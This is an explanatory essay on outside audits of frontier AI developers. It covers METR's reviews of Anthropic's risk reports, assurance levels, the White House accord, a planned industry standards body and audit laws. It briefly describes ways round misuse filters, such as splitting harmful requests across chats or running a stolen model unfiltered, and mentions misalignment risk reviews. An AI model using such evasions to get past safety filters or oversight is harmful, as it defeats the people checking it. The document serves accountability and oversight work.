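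Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. But three had originally thought it likely, and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and said afterwards that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

In its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, which used the same survey, METR wrote that all five respondents had changed their answers. It later learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result after the follow-up was 15 noes and one missing answer. The mistake was found only when METR reviewed the survey a second time.

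The survey's design matters more than the missing answer. Its lowest option was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Even 16 noes would therefore be almost no evidence of which estimate was closer to the truth. METR asked for an option such as "below 1%", or for exact percentages.

Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. If one in five people change their answer when asked again, asking all 16 again would, on average, turn one of the five worrying answers into a no and about two of the 11 noes into worrying answers. Asking only the five again can only reduce the number of worrying answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of these conversations. The survey's wording may also have influenced the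 answers, since the question was about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR read the survey questions and Anthropic's account of the answers, but it doesn't report speaking to any of the 16 respondents. It also had its own measurements of how Opus 4.6 performed on long software tasks. METR concluded that the claim was true based on those measurements and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

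The second claim was that this made the risk from automated R&D low in every field, including weapons development. Anthropic called AI research an "early proxy" for the others because it was the field the company understood best. METR thought AI research would probably be automated earlier, but said Anthropic needed to argue this explicitly, for example by comparing models with human experts in several fields. METR didn't investigate the claim deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons. It also objected that the danger could arise without full automation, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

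METR marked itself "uncertain" on whether the absence of full automation was enough to consider the risk low, but agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low in any field. It had its own test results for the first claim, but for the second it had mainly a plausible assumption and the lack of public reports to the contrary. A reader who knows only that METR agreed might not realize that it had checked one claim better than the other.

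Newer models have also become harder to test directly, and an evaluator whose tests are too easy has to rely more on the company. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on its own results, earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

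### A gap in the filters

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and revised its view of the past risk from those weapons. The Next Web reported the gap under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

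METR hadn't reviewed the February report's sections on these weapons. Even if it had, careful reading would probably not have revealed a gap that Anthropic didn't know about. To find it, a reviewer would have needed to compare the number of messages the models received with the number the classifiers checked. METR's early reviews depended largely on documents and answers that Anthropic supplied, so they were better suited to finding weak arguments than missing records.

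In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review of the August section "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report.

### When Anthropic must allow a review

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, but requires an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation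 GovAI, calls the first condition "a very high bar".

Anthropic's management judges whether a model meets the first condition. Its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) can decide that a report meets the second. According to Anthropic (2026), a change in April also let the Trust approve the reviewers and request a review in other cases. After the August report, The Next Web reported that the Trust had not yet requested a review.

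When the policy requires a review, the terms are better than those METR had in early 2026. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic may withhold parts of the report from them only for legal reasons. Reviewers can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic also commits to a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether the procedures kept risk low.

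In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's, which went further than Anthropic's policy required. It said evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that the six-member METR team has nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analyses.

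The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,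 and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it.

So much of the evidence is redacted that readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and it matters whether METR would say so if it thought Anthropic was wrong. METR expressed doubt about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that it would.

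## Plans to audit frontier AI developers

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports by agreement with Anthropic, which could have published them without review. In 2026 researchers, the White House and AI companies proposed plans to make outside audits routine for frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January, has the most detailed plan. Its lead author works at AVERI, and other contributors work at organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR and the company behind AIUC-1. They could gain if developers had to hire auditors, though they know better than most people what an auditor needs to see.

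In this plan, outside experts with access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Their audits cover misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

The auditor examines the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can be misleading about the rest. For example, an auditor might find that a filter that blocks requests for poisons works well in the public chatbot, while a version built for one large customer runs without it. An engineer might loosen the filter's threshold a week after the audit. A user might split a request for a poison into several chats that each look harmless, or a thief might copy the model and run it with no filter.

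### Four levels of confidence

The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can see | Main methods | What the auditor must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | The company's statements are true |
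| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; computing records, past incidents and records of decisions | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, interviews across departments, checking that the tested model is the one in use | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
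| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, safety-related internal messages, and anything else the auditor asks for | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice access to buildings | Hardware attestation, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

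*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January it described AAL-1 as already possible and forecast that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. It added that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn had some features of AAL-2, such as extensive access to internal data, but covered only part of the company's risks.

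AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", like the accountants' lower level, but some other professions wouldn't count such a short engagement as an audit. A higher level also doesn't mean a safer company, since an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

### The poison filter at each level

Suppose the chatbot company claims "our misuse filter blocks harmful requests". As before, the filter stops 59% of poison requests, but the company advertises 99%.

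For an AAL-1 audit, the auditor writes 500 poison requests and sends each one twice, first with the filter on and then with it off. The second run shows which requests the chatbot answers without the filter. If the filter blocks 295 of the 500, the auditor can report that the version supplied by the company blocked 59% of the test requests, give or take about four percentage points. This is much better evidence than the company's log because the auditor can count the requests that the filter misses. But the auditor has to trust that the company gives its customers the same version, and real poisoners may phrase their requests differently.

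An AAL-2 auditor can check whether the tested filter is the one in use and can read real messages that it let through. A simple random sample would contain hardly any poison requests, so the auditor concentrates on messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose there were 40,000 of these in June, and 600 were poison requests. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 30, from which the auditor could estimate that the filter had missed roughly 600 in that range. This would show that the 99% figure is wrong, even if the auditor didn't find the other 200 missed requests.

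The AAL-2 auditor could still overlook a whole product. If the company runs 20 versions of the chatbot and one lacks the filter, an auditor who examines five at random has a 75% chance of missing it. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its weapons classifiers shows that a company can overlook such a problem itself.

At AAL-3, the audit covers all 20 versions. An automated check could compare the number of messages each version receives with the number the filter reads, and would flag the unfiltered version almost immediately. If the company loosened the threshold in July, the auditor's certificate would lapse until someone tested the new setting. The auditor could then make a claim about the whole year and every known service, as long as the company hadn't tampered with the monitoring.

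A dishonest company might run an unfiltered service on computers it kept off its books. An AAL-4 audit is designed to find such computers through hardware records, surprise visits and a full account of the company's computing power. If it found none, the auditor could conclude that the company had run no significant unfiltered service, even in secret.

In this example the lowest level, AAL-1, is enough to correct the biggest error, because the company chose a flattering denominator but hid nothing. AAL-1 would be nearly useless for a claim such as "we have not secretly trained a more dangerous model", since the company could just not mention the model. The right level therefore depends on the claim as well as the company.

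### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should do four things:

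1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. These should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check those controls and make sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
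4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", though the third commitment requires roughly that. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to make the steps law over time, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement a start.

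Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's third commitment, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is a weaker test than it may appear, because the company decides what it intends, as it does when it writes its own controls for a SOC 2 examination. A filter meant only to block high-scoring messages would pass even if it missed 800 poison requests a month. An auditor could interpret the phrase more broadly and ask whether the filter stops people from getting help with poisons, but the commitment does not require this.

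The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines that the White House published:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
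| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check its compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, also describes the accord as nonbinding. None of the deadlines is for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who reports in 2028.

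The deadlines require the company to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the controls, so the two may sign a contract before either knows which standards the auditor will use. This could help if the auditor objects to weak standards before the company adopts them, but an auditor who helps to write the standards will later be partly checking their own work. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a board committee that meets in January is unlikely to have the results of one that began in December.

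The four commitments also don't require the auditor's report to be published. The report goes to the board committee, which can be useful because directors have the power to make managers fix problems. But a customer or regulator would learn only that the company has an external auditor, and if every signatory has one, that fact has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

California's SB 53 can sometimes make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a large developer writes into its safety framework that an external auditor will test its filters every year, and no auditor does, the state's Attorney General could sue.

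### Who counts as an auditor

The most specific criticism of the accord came from Desai (2026), the head of an auditing firm, in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune. Desai points out that the companies must obtain independent assessments, but nobody has defined who is qualified to make them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might give a specialist team several months and wide access, while another might hire the consultants who designed its controls to check a small part of them.

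Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality checks, with accreditation where appropriate. These rules would probably bring business to firms such as Schellman, and they could keep out small research groups that understand the models better but have no accreditation. The criticism is still correct, because the accord's wording leaves these terms undefined. Desai also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

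*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the lead auditor own no shares in the company and that other team members disclose any they hold. The audit firm shouldn't depend heavily on one client or sell consulting services to companies it audits. At higher levels, a larger firm could combine specialists in model testing, biology, computer security and corporate governance, with the lead auditor responsible for the whole report.

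The rule about dependence on one client is hard to apply to AI audits. In other kinds of audit, one client can usually provide no more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A $1 million audit would be a negligible share of a global accounting firm's income, but 20% of the income of a specialist group that earns $5 million a year. A strict limit would therefore favor the accounting firms, although the specialists may be better at eliciting a model's capabilities. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, which seems reasonable if the auditor publishes the client's share of its fees.

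Payment creates a related problem, as it did in Gujarat, because an auditor may fear that it will lose next year's contract if it writes a bad report. *Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 it would require someone other than the audited company to pay. Under the accord, the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

Developers can already choose from ready-made products. Desai mentions a new joint offering from the AICPA and the company behind AIUC-1, which combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is a sensible combination for a business that wants to know whether its customer-service agent leaks data. It would be a poor substitute for an audit of a frontier developer, because neither part is designed to test what the developer's unreleased models can do.

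### The industry's own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to settle some of these questions themselves. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three companies had been discussing a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one. The proposed body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

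Li (2026), in a Chinese summary of further reporting by The Information, gives the planned name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting incidents, and work out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. It would also accredit auditors, which could fill the gap Desai describes.

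The planners had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some planners doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The planners also had not decided which companies would have to take part. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, although SAFA might include them later if their models became capable enough.

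This leaves SAFA open to two nearly opposite complaints. If the largest developers write demanding standards, they may shut out smaller competitors who can't afford to meet them. But easy standards would leave accredited auditors confirming only that companies meet weak requirements. Both could happen at once, for example if the standards require a lot of paperwork but few difficult tests.

FINRA's authority also rests on legal backing, which the plan for SAFA lacks. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the SEC oversees it and approves its rules. A developer that disliked a SAFA decision could presumably leave, unless a law or its customers made membership necessary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that such design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style body for AI worked.

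*Frontier AI Auditing* instead proposes a body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish bad ones. The government would have final approval of the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This seems a better fit for auditing than FINRA's model, because the audited companies wouldn't control the organisation that decides who may audit them.

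The candidates for SAFA's leadership show how few people have the necessary expertise. Li reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on a list of possible scientific advisers, though the planners hadn't approached everyone on it. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, so Barnes could be advising a body that accredits METR and that Anthropic helped to create. SAFA could manage this conflict by keeping Barnes out of decisions about METR, which would require a written rule.

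Several of the same companies had already founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which also works on safety and standards. Someone who had been involved in the Forum's work told The Information that a new organisation wouldn't necessarily solve the problems of governing AI, since companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by founding one. SAFA's planners want it to have more power than the Forum, including a direct role in testing.

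Politics also shaped the plan. The White House had considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry and had drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected. Zuckerberg reportedly also advised Trump against the companies' own standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Zuckerberg and Huang later signed the accord, which suggests that they didn't expect it to restrict them much.

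### Making audits compulsory

Congress hasn't filled the gap. At the end of September it was at an impasse, according to Duball, and Trump still opposed new federal legislation. The House has a discussion draft from June, *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but it has no legal force. Its definitions cover one organisation's control of another through an intermediary. Any audit law would need a similar definition to stop a developer from hiring an auditor that it owns through a holding company.

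In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the large models it covered to hire an outside auditor each year from 2026 to check whether they complied with the bill's safety duties. Developers would also have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Neither SB 53, which became law a year later, nor New York's RAISE Act requires outside audits.

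The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to meet that duty. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

A developer that follows the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for these serious risks, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and good information security. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and it may not store or analyse their test questions or the model's answers without permission.

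A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. A public call open for 20 working days is one example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but it also gives a developer little reason to make its offer to evaluators attractive.

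The table compares the accord with the vetoed Californian bill and the European Code.

| | White House accord | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer, from people who meet the Code's criteria |
| What may the auditor see? | Not specified | Unredacted documents needed for the audit | The model and enough information to test it properly |
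| What does the public see? | No report required | A redacted copy of the auditor's report | A summary of the developer's own report, if needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| What follows a bad finding? | The company should fix the problem, with a board committee overseeing it | The Attorney General could ask for the full report and sue over violations | The developer must consider it before release, and the European Commission can step in |

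In all three, the developer chooses the auditor. Under the AI Act, however, the European Commission can evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like Gujarat's surprise backchecks, the Commission's evaluations could make ordinary evaluations more honest if they happen often enough for developers to take them seriously.

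The evaluations under the Code are also narrower than the audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An evaluator tests a specific model for specific risks, much like an AAL-1 auditor, and might never learn that the company is running another version without the safeguards. SB 1047's auditor, by contrast, would have examined the company's procedures and internal controls, but might have approved a well-documented test without checking whether the test was any good.

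### Too few auditors, too many secrets

The shortage of qualified people is a serious obstacle. METR's team at Anthropic has six members. If each of the six companies in the accord needed a team of that size for each of the four types of risk in *Frontier AI Auditing*, together they would need 144 auditors. This is a rough estimate, since some experts could work on several audits and some companies need less scrutiny. But all six companies have promised to hire an auditor by the same date, and the developers are trying to hire the same experts, probably at much higher salaries.

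Supporters of audits answer that demand will attract people to the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting former employees of AI companies work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties, and having accounting firms subcontract the model testing to specialists. These ideas could help within a year or two. Until then, a law requiring AAL-2 audits of dozens of developers would probably produce many weak audits, so it makes sense to begin with the few companies with the most capable models.

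Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets or be hacked. This is reasonable, since thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, and an auditor who works for several competitors could pass on ideas without meaning to. Auditors can reduce the risk by working in the developer's offices on monitored computers, by dividing sensitive material among different people, or by running tests inside secure enclaves. A basic audit (AAL-1) doesn't require giving the auditor a copy of the model, so security is a poor reason to refuse one, though it is a better reason to be careful about AAL-3, where the auditor sees everything.

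Secrecy also limits what readers can see, as when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's evidence. A fuller audit would involve even more confidential material, so its conclusion might be more reliable but harder for the public to check. Regulators could read the full report on the public's behalf, but only if the law gives them access.

Another objection is that the tests aren't good enough yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that there is no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI. An auditor can repeat a company's test exactly and still learn little about whether a model would behave well outside the test. More access doesn't fully solve this, because there may be no known way to test for that behavior.

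This objection applies much more to some claims than to others. An auditor needs no new science to find out whether the filter was running on every product, whether the tested model is the one on sale, or whether managers ignored a failed test. For less mature tests, the auditor can write down the questions, the measurements and the pass mark before seeing any results. This makes a bad result harder to explain away, though it doesn't improve the test itself. The auditor should refuse to give an overall opinion on a claim that no available test can settle.

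Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A developer large enough to fall under SB 53's strictest duties would spend less than 0.2% of its annual revenue on a $1 million audit. A startup with $5 million in revenue would spend at least 6% of it on the cheapest AAL-1 audit, and Desai warns that high prices could leave smaller developers out. For the leading companies, delay may matter more than the fee, because a six-month audit can't be finished before every release when new models appear every few weeks. To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing new models when they appear, and using automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

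Some critics of the accord fear that audits will reassure the public without making AI much safer. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Rugaber and colleagues quote, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. Audits can't slow the race or compensate victims, but they can give regulators and courts some of the reliable facts they need about what a company did, so liability and audits could reinforce each other.

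To prevent false reassurance, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every report state its assurance level, its scope and any reservations. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. Conclusions would expire when the product changed. These rules would help careful readers, but most people will see only a headline or a badge, just as the chatbot company's customers saw "Independently verified".

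If all six companies pass the first round of audits, that would be a reason to suspect the auditors of being lax. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of having a bad filter, and a careful auditor passes 90% of good filters and 20% of bad ones. All six companies would then pass only about 11% of the time. If the auditors instead passed 98% of filters whatever their quality, all six would pass 89% of the time.

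A careful auditor might find problems at every company and still issue six clean opinions, because a company can usually fix a fault before the auditor publishes the report. Readers could tell a careful audit from a lax one if each report listed the faults that the auditor found and the company fixed, but none of the accord's four commitments requires this.
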